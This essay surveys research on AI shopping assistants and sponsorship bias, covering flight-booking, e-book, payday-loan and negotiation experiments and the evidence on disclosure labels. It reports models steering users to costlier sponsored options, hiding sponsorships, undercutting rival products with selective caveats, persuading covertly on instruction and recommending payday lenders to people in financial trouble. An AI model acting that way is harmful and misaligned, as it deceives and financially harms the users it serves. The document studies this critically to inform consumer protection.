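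The consumer's position differs most from the shop's in how easily outcomes can be measured. The $5 payment works because anyone can count the leftover calendars in January, although the bakery's losses under scan-based trading suggest that it matters who counts. A target average works only if somebody counts the sales correctly. The consumer's nearest equivalent to the payment for leftovers is a refund, which makes an unwanted purchase costly to the seller and so discourages an agent from ordering too much printer ink. A refund does not help with the $450 purchase, because the buyer wanted the item and has no reason to return it. To give the provider a similar reason not to steer the buyer, someone would have to charge it for the $25 difference, but only the provider has a record of the $425 offer.

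## Experiments on AI models told to favour a sponsor

In an experiment, researchers can invent the offers and so know which ones an agent passed over, which a user usually cannot see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models from seven families in this way. Each model played a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from a few airlines. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise those airlines' flights, so it had to choose between the company's interests and the user's. The user had a fixed route and date and did not know all the flights on offer.

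The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that a model's tendency to favour a particular airline could not be mistaken for sponsorship bias.

Their list of seven possible conflicts is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers say only what they believe, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and speak clearly. In each conflict, the choice that helps the company breaks at least one of these rules.

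| Conflict | Choice that favours the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, and the sponsored one costs more | Recommend the sponsored one | 18 of 23 did so in more than half of trials |
| The user asks to buy from a firm that is not a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor's product first | All did so at times; GPT-5.1 in 88% of trials |
| The user is comparing a sponsored product with another | Lie about the sponsored one or flatter it | No false facts, but much flattery from some models |
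| The user might distrust a sponsored recommendation | Leave out the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Leave out the flaw | 21% on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Send the user to a sponsor's service | All did the task, but many advertised the service too |
| The sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway | All but one did so in at least 60% of trials |

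### The cheaper flight and the sponsored one

In the main experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83 per cent of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70, GPT-5.1 in 50, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28. Wu and colleagues describe that flight as almost twice as expensive as the other, which may be an understatement. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication that copied the original prompts, gives fares of $1,200 to $1,500 for the sponsored flight and $500 to $700 for the other, on comparable schedules. At the midpoints of those ranges, a user who took the sponsored flight would pay $750 more.

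The main results include no trials without a sponsor, so they rest on the assumption, which seems safe enough, that a model without one would nearly always have picked the cheaper of two similar flights. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference to the results.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users in 64.1 per cent of trials and to poorer users in 48.6 per cent. They could infer a user's wealth from details such as occupation. A charitable reading is that $750 matters less to a rich traveller, but the richer users had not said they were willing to pay it.

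Gemini 3 Pro was among the models most sensitive to wealth, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it. The introduction has 74 per cent for richer users and 27 per cent for poorer ones, while the results section has zero for poorer ones. Zero is probably right, since only 74 and zero average out at the reported 37, and 27 per cent is the figure for Claude 4.5 Opus. (A reported gap of 57 points between the two groups fits neither version.)

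On average, reasoning before answering raised the sponsored share by 17.5 points for richer users and lowered it by 9 points for poorer users, though the drop is within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues mention reasoning as a possible remedy in their conclusion, but these averages support that for poorer users at best. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception, since with extended thinking it never recommended the sponsored flight to a richer user.

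Larger models served users better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### What the commission was worth

In a further test, the researchers told the models the commission rate (1, 10 or 20 per cent) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000). They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

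log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. With fares of $600 and $1,350, the extra $750 is three-quarters of the wealth of a user with $1,000, but less than 0.5 per cent for a user with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent increases the company's income from $13.50 to $270.

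Most models responded to the user's loss, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. They behaved somewhat differently from the adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's economic model, who is swayed by how much more one seller pays than another. Many of the AI models favoured the sponsor because the prompt asked them to, and a small commission might distort their advice about as much as a large one. The estimates are less informative for models that almost always recommended the sponsor, because a higher commission could hardly make them do so more often.

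When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one in 21.4 per cent of trials on average. Wu and colleagues link the lower rate to an inference that a user is unlikely to buy a ticket they cannot afford, which matters to the company's sales as much as to the user. When the user could afford neither flight, the average was 31.5 per cent.

### Interrupting a purchase

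In the second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and asked to book a flight on it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time. GPT-5.1 did so in 88 per cent of trials on average; the 94 per cent in the paper's abstract is for only one of the four combinations of user type and reasoning setting. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives 28 per cent for poorer users and 50 per cent for richer ones, but the accompanying table gives between 56 and 90 per cent, depending on the setting.

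The sponsored flights cost much more than the ones users had chosen, so interrupting to suggest them did little to help users. The models did not misstate prices, flight times or stopovers, but several described the sponsored flight in more favourable terms than the user's own choice. Grok 4.1 Fast did this 96 per cent of the time when it mentioned the sponsored flight, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

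The models that left out the price were mostly older or weaker ones. Among the newer models, Qwen 3 Next did so in 24 per cent of cases on average, and the 29 per cent in the introduction is again for a single combination. Leaving out the sponsorship was much more common. GPT-5.1 failed to mention it in 89 per cent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98 per cent, but Grok 4.1 Fast in only a little over a third. Grok recommended the sponsor most often but was also one of the models more likely to disclose the sponsorship, so a buyer who trusted whichever assistant disclosed its sponsors would have trusted Grok over Claude.

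### Homework and payday loans

Wu and colleagues tested services as well as goods. In one test, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote commercial study aids when the student needed them. Every model tried to solve the problem, so none withheld help to create business for the sponsor. But Grok 4.1 Fast advertised a study aid in 47 per cent of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 per cent, while GPT-5.1 never did.

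In the other test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The model's instructions were to promote them when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 per cent of trials, and every other model did so in at least 60 per cent. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next recommended them every time.

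### A replication, and how the measurement can go wrong

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models from the original test. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53 per cent. Two Qwen models released in February and April 2026, too late for the original test, did so in 81 and 73 per cent. Payday lenders appeared in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. Both counts include any replies that warned against the lenders, but a check of 30 replies suggested that these were rare.

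Their first attempt had produced far more reassuring numbers. Both teams used another language model to judge the replies, but in the first attempt the judge often reached its length limit before giving a verdict. The software recorded those trials as unclear, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 per cent. In another case the judge read the assistant's private reasoning along with its reply, found the word "sponsoring" there and counted it as disclosure. As a result, only 3 per cent of replies appeared to hide the sponsorship, when the original test had led them to expect about 96 per cent. A company testing its own agent could make either mistake in good faith and publish the result.

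The percentages for individual models are already out of date. Developers have since replaced the leading commercial models in the original test, and Maier and colleagues could no longer access GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 Mini. They measured a lower rate for GPT-4o than the original figures implied, and suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. It is more likely to remain true that one mild sentence in a system prompt can be enough to make a model favour a sponsor, and that models respond to it very differently.

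The experiments are also weak evidence of how often this happens to real customers. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, nobody bought a ticket, and price was the only important difference between the flights. A real travel site might give a firmer instruction, or train the model to prefer its partners, which neither study tested. It might also favour its partners less, for fear of losing customers. Testing whether people follow such recommendations requires experiments on human shoppers.

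### Telling the agent whom it works for

A deployer may be able to make an AI agent favour sponsors without telling it to. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma examined this in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), also circulated as *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*. They varied which party a shopping agent was delegated to, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. Their subtitle reports that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias". If so, a marketplace could bias its assistant's choices towards sponsors with a job description that looks harmless to anyone checking the prompt for improper instructions.

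In a similar experiment, Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to act only for the customer, only for the booking company, or for both equally. Most models moved in the expected direction, but many still fell well short of putting the customer first. For DeepSeek-R1, rates ranged from 3 to 50 per cent for users of one income group and from 51 to 99 per cent for the other, so the user's apparent wealth still mattered a great deal whatever role the model was given.

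Two developers' models did not follow the pattern. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often under nearly every version of the prompt, often in more than 90 per cent of trials, even when told to act only for the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended the sponsor much less often under every version, including the one that told it to act only for the company. Perhaps any mention of competing interests made the conflict more salient to these models, and they resolved it in opposite ways. A deployer that tells its agent to act only in the customer's interest cannot assume that the agent will do so.

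### Agents with no sponsor

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tests agents without telling them to favour anyone. Its simulator, ACES, shows an agent a mock web store with eight products and asks it to buy one. The researchers shuffle the products' positions, vary their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attach tags at random. If agents buy a product more often when it has a tag, the tag must be the cause.

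A "Sponsored" tag made these agents slightly less likely to choose a product. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time, the tag lowered the rate to 8.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 7.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge, which is the store's own endorsement, raised it to 24.3, 19.9 and 42.6 per cent respectively. Later tests with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro found effects in the same directions.

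So a sponsorship that makes an independent agent a little less likely to buy can make a sponsored agent much more likely to recommend the product. But the store can still influence an independent agent, because the store awards the badge. With Claude Sonnet 4, the badge offset a 92 per cent rise in price, so a $20 product that gained it could cost $38.40 and sell as often as before. A marketplace could give the badge to its own products or to those that earn it the highest commission, and the agent would treat it as evidence of quality. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* counts real badges such as "Amazon's Choice" among the things a platform controls.

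Steering of this kind would leave no trace in the system prompt. It would also work on an agent that the buyer owned and configured, so owning the agent does not fully protect the buyer. To detect it, a tester would have to move the badge to another product and see whether the agent then chose that product. ACES does not show that any marketplace awards badges dishonestly, and an agent is right to give some weight to a badge that reflects quality.

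The agents' wariness of sponsored products gives buyers only limited protection. An advertiser usually pays for a better position as well as a tag, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row of the page to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. The agent also has to recognise the advertisement. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined public servers that supply agents with information and tools. Few of the servers carried advertising, but only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 advertisements found had an explicit sponsored label. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) infers that agents may discount labelled advertisements while giving extra weight to signals that look organic or authoritative.

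An independent agent might also correct a platform's bias. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product and compared their choices with those of Amazon's Buy Box, the algorithm that picks the default seller. The models gave different weights to price, ratings and delivery time. Even so, the study suggests that agents designed around the user could counterbalance algorithms designed around the platform.

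### What reduces the bias

Maier and colleagues achieved the largest improvement by adding a request that a user could make, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, for a neutral comparison table first. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the open-weight models and from 53 per cent to zero in OpenAI's two models. Some of this drop may have come from replies that listed the fares without recommending any, though such replies still leave the user better informed.

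The request works only for a user who thinks to make it and then reads the table. Someone who has asked an agent to buy printer ink whenever it runs low will do neither. A deployer could also tell its agent not to produce such tables. And a table of fares doesn't help a user whose assistant recommends a payday lender. Maier and colleagues see no remedy for that case except safety training by the developer.

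Instructions aimed at a particular bias have had mixed results. In ACES, telling agents to ignore a product's position barely helped, but also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the advantage of the "Overall Pick" badge. Buyers may therefore get better results by telling an agent what to prioritise than by telling it what to ignore.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether models recommend research papers for their prestige. Mild instructions to disregard authority made three leading commercial models more likely to change their choice because of it. Across the study, such instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations more than they reduced its influence on their choices. If sponsorship works the same way, an agent's stated reasons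 would be poor evidence that an instruction to disregard it had worked.

More reasoning reduces bias caused by page layout. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the model used little reasoning effort. The deployer sets the reasoning effort and normally pays for the extra computing. But the flight experiment suggests that more reasoning may worsen bias towards a sponsor when the user seems rich.

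Training is the least explored remedy. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended payday lenders, which shows that a model can refuse a harmful promotion when its prompt names the sponsor. This result does not show which part of the model's training was responsible, or whether the same training would stop a model from recommending an overpriced but harmless flight.

### Obedience or disloyalty

One can argue that a model which recommends the sponsored flight is doing its job, and that any disloyalty to the user is the deployer's. The deployer built the service and told the model what to promote, and the version of OpenAI's rules that Riedl and Desai describe ranked such instructions above the user's. Businesses could hardly build on a model that ignored their instructions whenever it thought a customer could do better elsewhere. A travel site may promote its partners, as a shop may choose what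 to put in its window. A model that overrode the site for the user's benefit would also have to apply its developer's idea of what benefits the user, which is how the phonograph buyer ended up paying more for animal welfare.

Wu and colleagues argue that a low rate of sponsored recommendations, which they call "baseline moral override", should not count as a simple failure to follow instructions, because their instruction left the model a choice. Claude 4.5 Opus acted on the suggestion in 28 per cent of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast acted on the same suggestion in 83 per cent, so the difference came from the models. Maier and colleagues side with those who think developers should align models with the user's preferences rather than the operator's. They attribute the effect of such a mild suggestion to the system prompt's privileged position.

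Some of the results look more like failures of judgement or training than obedience to anyone. The models that recommended payday lenders were allowed to do so only where it was necessary for the user's benefit, and an expensive loan seems unlikely to have met that condition. GPT-5.1 kept recommending the sponsor even after the prompt told it to act only for the customer, so it disregarded part of the deployer's instructions as well as the customer's interest.

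The buyer loses the $750 whether the model is merely obeying or has real discretion, but the difference affects who should prevent the loss. A developer can train a model that has discretion to use it for the user, but if the model merely obeys, the remedy has to bind the deployer. The gap between Claude and Grok suggests that developers have some influence. However, the deployer chooses the model, and a firm that wants its sponsors favoured can pick one that complies. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents in general to favour the platform's interests, because the platform controls them and they follow its business logic. Wu and colleagues would hold websites responsible as well as model providers, because a deployer could steer most of the models they tested towards the user's interests.

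## Experiments on human shoppers and whether disclosure protects them

Nobody bought a ticket in the flight experiments, so they could not show whether travellers would have followed the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. In two experiments, whose predictions the researchers had registered in advance, each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles and expected to receive it. (The researchers could not deliver the books in the end and paid out the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the study.)

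A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so the sponsored books should have suited people as well as the others on average. One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. For the first chatbot group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the second, the researchers told it to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship. For the third, they told it to push just as hard, but a warning said the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. For the fourth, they told it to persuade people without arousing suspicion.

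| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Change in that share after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
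| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Results did not differ significantly among the five models used (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). In the flight experiment, however, Claude and Grok behaved very differently from each other. The most likely reason is that the flight prompt made a mild suggestion, whereas the book prompt gave a firm order. The prompt that told the model to keep the sponsorship secret also stated that participants had agreed to be deceived. A deployer that writes a forceful enough prompt may not need to look for a compliant model.

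The models rarely lied, but they wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, praised it almost without exception and often linked it to the shopper's tastes. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Caveats and flat descriptions were the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, this does not prove that the caveats changed anyone's mind. If they did, a label on the sponsored book is in the wrong place, because the shopper would not learn from it that the assistant had undersold the other four.

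### Why a drop of 5.7 points may be chance

With labels and a warning, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent. Each figure comes from about 400 people, and a different 400 would have given a slightly different one. The standard error, which measures the usual size of this chance variation, is about 2.4 points for the first figure and 2.5 for the second. For the difference between them it is

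√(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points

The drop of 5.7 points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If labels had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent. Salvi and colleagues compared every pair of the five groups, and with ten comparisons, at least one large gap is more likely to appear by chance. After they adjusted for this, the figure rose to 47 per cent.

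This is some way from showing that labels do nothing. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, and the researchers had chosen the size of the groups to detect effects of about 10 points. They could easily have missed a label that protected one shopper in twenty. On the other hand, even a reduction of 15.2 points would leave 46 per cent choosing a sponsored book, far more than with chat placement alone. (The two groups also took part at different times, in late January and the second week of February 2026, so the comparison is not strictly a randomised one.)

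Labels did help people notice bias. For the detection score, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. The score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the labelled group, 39.9 per cent reported bias, compared with 22.3 per cent of those who faced the same persuasion without labels. People in the labelled group who reported bias usually named the right books. The labelled group's score of 35.1 per cent probably understates what its members knew, because a shopper who had read every label could reasonably decide that open advertising is not bias and report none.

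Hiding the intent cut the detection score to 9.5 per cent, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 14.8 percentage points lower than in the labelled group. Both groups were part of the same randomised experiment. A provider might therefore lose fewer sales by labelling its sponsored goods than by toning down its sales pitch to avoid notice. If so, providers have little reason to oppose a labelling rule.

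### Whether the shoppers lost anything

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. People who had used the persuasive chatbot rated their experience higher than those who had used the search page (4.16 out of 5, against 3.85) and were about as confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced participants.

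The experiment shows that a seller's assistant can redirect buyers, but it does not show that they were worse off. It was also poorly suited to detecting a loss, because the sponsored book was picked at random from five that matched the shopper's request, all from lists of readers' favourites, and it cost the shopper nothing. Real sponsors have to recover what they pay for promotion, and the sponsored flight cost about $750 more than the other.

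The dollar test can also miss a real loss, because it compares the chosen book with money rather than with the book the shopper would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a shopper would value one book at $3, but the chatbot talks them into another that they value at $2. They have lost $1 of value, but they would still keep the book rather than take a dollar. Participants also decided soon after hearing the sales pitch, so some may have kept a book because the pitch had inflated its value to them. Even by this test, persuasion may have made participants modestly less likely to keep the book, since its effect compared with the search group could be anywhere from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 13.8.

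The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and what the study was about, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In each of the three groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. In the unlabelled group, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched from the dollar to the book. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. Some of those who gave it up may have been annoyed at the manipulation rather than disappointed in the book. The labelled group changed its mind as much as the unlabelled one, so people apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

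Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, recorded participants' preferences before giving them personalised recommendations, so that any loss from biased advice could be measured. Participants chose options of higher expected value with an unbiased algorithm than with a biased one. They were willing to pay for the better algorithm, but far too little. For each $1 increase in the estimated gain from switching, the amount they would pay rose by only 15 cents on average. This gives reason to doubt that buyers will protect themselves by paying for an independent agent.

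### What happens when human advisers disclose

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The best-known reason to doubt disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In its experiment, people were rewarded for accurately estimating an uncertain quantity, using advice from someone whose incentives could differ from theirs. They did not discount the advice enough even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Advisers could give more biased advice after disclosing the conflict, partly because they felt the other person had been warned and partly to offset the discount they expected.

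A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a jar of coins is worth $20 and the adviser gains from a high estimate. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the client takes off $1, arriving at $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the client takes off $4, arriving at $24. The client discounts the advice by four times as much but is now off by $4 instead of $3. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) ran further experiments on advisers' exaggeration and sense of moral licence in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

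Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives three conditions for disclosure to work. People must be able to estimate how much the conflict has influenced the advice, they must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure itself must not do harm. The first is hard because people tend to think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, although much biased advice is unintentional, and because patients who accept that doctors in general are biased seldom believe it of their own doctor. A figure that people have heard also continues to influence their judgement after they decide to ignore it.

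The e-book experiment suggests that shoppers with an AI assistant have much the same difficulty discounting its advice. It gives no sign that disclosure makes the assistant exaggerate more, since the models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without, though they occasionally presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality. But the prompt in both versions told them to persuade as strongly as they could, which left little room for more exaggeration. The deployer is the one with a reason to react to a labelling rule, and could do so by writing a pushier prompt, a possibility nobody has tested.

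Laboratory experiments on human advisers have had mixed results, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the harm. Cain and Banker doubt the favourable results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The chatbots recommending books mostly emphasised some details and left out others, which is harder for a shopper to correct than a lie.

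In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment with jars of coins but gave advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition, like repeated dealing, restrains an agent only if its users can tell when it has served them badly.

### Labels and warnings on other AI assistants

The closest study to the e-book experiment is *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail*, from the German research institute NIM. In it, 555 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland imagined buying a tablet in a shop with help from a digital sales assistant. The assistant recommended one of three tablets, and participants then chose among them. Some participants saw a sponsorship label on the recommended tablet, some saw one on a different tablet and some saw no label. The label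 had no direct effect on whether people followed the recommendation.

Labeling a tablet as sponsored made the assistant seem less honest, and people who thought it less honest followed its advice less. The effect was about the same when the label was on a tablet the assistant had not recommended. Shoppers therefore seem to have taken the label as information about the whole assistant, which is more useful than information about one tablet. But the loss of trust disappeared when the assistant was a talking avatar instead of a plain touchscreen. A retailer that must label sponsored goods could therefore recover the lost trust by making its assistant more engaging. Participants spent no money, so the result may not carry over to real purchases.

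Shoppers also have to notice a label for it to protect them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. They report that 49 per cent of participants noticed no advertisements even with a disclosure, which appeared in a corner of the screen. People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies with none, while the disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several instead asked the chatbot about its advertising. This helps only if the chatbot answers truthfully, and the models in the flight experiment often did not mention their sponsors.

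Disclosure might work better by changing what providers build. For *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They preferred it closer to the end of the reply when it was labelled than when it was not. A provider that had to label its advertisements and wanted to please users would therefore have some reason to keep them out of the advice itself. These are stated preferences about layout, and nobody made a purchase.

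The result most favourable to disclosure concerns the seller's motive rather than any particular product. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites experimental work by Farmer and Harding (2026), who found that explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product an AI recommends, relative to a human's recommendation. Customers behave in roughly the same way in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where a visible commission lowers the price a seller can charge. Tannenbaum, whose company is associated with a commercial sales agent, also cites Yang, Gu and Chen (2023) on the penalty buyers impose on an automated seller they see as single-mindedly pursuing profit.

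People can react strongly to a disclosure without being better protected by it. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), purchases fell by more than 79 per cent when customers learned that the seller was an AI. Customers could not tell from this whether the offer was good, and some may have turned down a purchase that would have suited them.

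### Four things a provider could disclose

A provider could disclose who supplied the agent, who pays it, that a given item is sponsored, or which options the agent left out. Experiments on one of these disclosures provide little evidence about the others.

| What the provider discloses | What the $450 buyer would learn | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the agent | Which company is behind it | None of these experiments varied it |
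| Who pays the agent | That one of the sellers has a deal with that company | Cain and colleagues, with human advisers; Farmer and Harding come close, with signals of a profit motive |
| That an item is sponsored | That the $450 offer is a paid promotion | Salvi and colleagues, with a general warning; NIM; Tang and colleagues |
| Which options it left out | That another seller charges $425 | None of these experiments |

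Most of the evidence on AI assistants therefore concerns labels on individual items, presumably because online shops already use such labels. The warning in the e-book experiment went a little further, but it did not tell people who was paying or how much. Knowing who supplied an agent should help shoppers who would otherwise assume a marketplace's assistant is neutral. But it could also increase trust if the marketplace is familiar, and it is hard to guess which effect is larger without an experiment.

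Disclosing omitted options looks the most useful, though it is untested. A buyer who learns that an offer is sponsored still has to guess how much the sponsorship distorted the choice, which is the first of Cain's conditions and the one people handle badly. Showing the buyer the $425 offer removes the guesswork, because the $25 difference is visible. The e-book experiment does not show how people would respond to this disclosure, since its chatbot displayed all five books and steered only by describing them. Maier and colleagues came closer by requesting a neutral table of fares, but they measured what the models then recommended, not what travellers did.

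Showing buyers the rejected offers is also difficult in practice. An agent may reject hundreds, and a buyer who delegated the search to save time will not read them all. If the provider selects a few to display, it can choose ones that make the sponsored offer look good. The provider might have to show the cheapest rejected offer that met the buyer's stated requirements, and someone would have to check that it did.

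### When the agent buys without asking

In all of these experiments, a person saw the disclosure and then made a choice. An agent with standing instructions to buy printer ink whenever it runs low makes the choice itself, so no person sees a "Sponsored" label on the ink until the order is complete. Telling the buyer afterwards probably achieves less, because returning working ink takes more effort than reversing a decision did for the e-book shoppers. They only had to give one answer on a screen, and on balance about five in a hundred changed their minds.

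Disclosures about the agent itself can still reach buyers at setup, when they could learn who supplied the agent and who pays it, and decide not to use it. But setup may happen months before the purchase, and the provider may have signed new sponsors since. The buyer could also tell the agent to ask before it buys anything sponsored. The buyer would then see the label again, but checking it would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and this works only if the agent follows the instruction.

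The agent can read the label, and in the mock store described earlier, independent shopping agents became slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag. But when the seller supplies the agent, only the agent reads the label before the purchase, and the company that the sponsor pays controls that agent.

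## Experiments on negotiation and leaked willingness to pay

So far the agent has chosen among fixed-price offers. When the agent negotiates the price instead, the buyer can get the right product from the right seller and still pay too much, because the price depends partly on what each side knows about the other.

Suppose a buyer values a camera at $500 and the seller's cost is $300. Any price in between leaves both better off, and an even split of the $200 gain gives a price of $400. Now let the seller make a final offer, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. If the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is somewhere between $300 and $500, with every figure equally likely, an offer of p succeeds with probability (500 − p)/200, so:

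expected profit = (p − 300) × (500 − p) ÷ 200

A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit has the highest expected earnings when asking for $400. A seller who learns that the limit is $500 can ask for $499 instead. The seller makes the final offer in both cases, so the buyer pays $99 more solely because the limit leaked. This loss approaches $100 as the offer approaches the limit.

The same leak would not hurt a buyer whose limit is $380. That buyer would have refused to pay $400, but a seller who knows the limit can offer the camera for $379. Leaks can therefore produce extra sales, and the buyers who lose are those willing to pay a lot.

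Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Know What?* that an agent needs to know the most its user will pay to decide when to accept, make a counteroffer or walk away, and that a seller who learns this limit knows how much more it could charge. A buyer's own agent can at least try to keep the limit secret. If the seller supplies the agent, the seller may have the limit as soon as the buyer enters it.

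### What a loyal agent gives away

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much a seller can learn from conversation alone. One AI agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking for up to four turns with a second agent, which played a sales assistant. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. All three agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

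The researchers set the buyer's willingness to pay at six levels. Half of the buyers' agents received it as a dollar budget and were told to keep it strictly confidential. The others received no figure, only a description of a person, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile with an expensive system at home. Each average below comes from 60 conversations.

| Willingness to pay | Average estimate, agent given a description | Average estimate, agent given a confidential budget |
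|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Each extra $100 of willingness to pay raised the estimate by about $100 with descriptions, but by only $21 with confidential budgets.

Many agents said that they were shopping for a student or an audiophile, but when the researchers had another model remove occupations, possessions and similar clues from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $93 per $100. The way the agents shopped was still informative. The student's agent deliberated over a $40 difference between two pairs, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and did not hesitate at a price of $399.99. Removing all financial language from the descriptions themselves weakened the effect a little more, to $85.

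No real shopper took part, however. The researchers decided that a fictional music enthusiast would pay $300, and a language model reading the conversation estimated roughly the same amount. When they wrote two other descriptions for the same $300 level, the average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer. Real music enthusiasts also differ from one another, so a real seller would presumably make larger errors.

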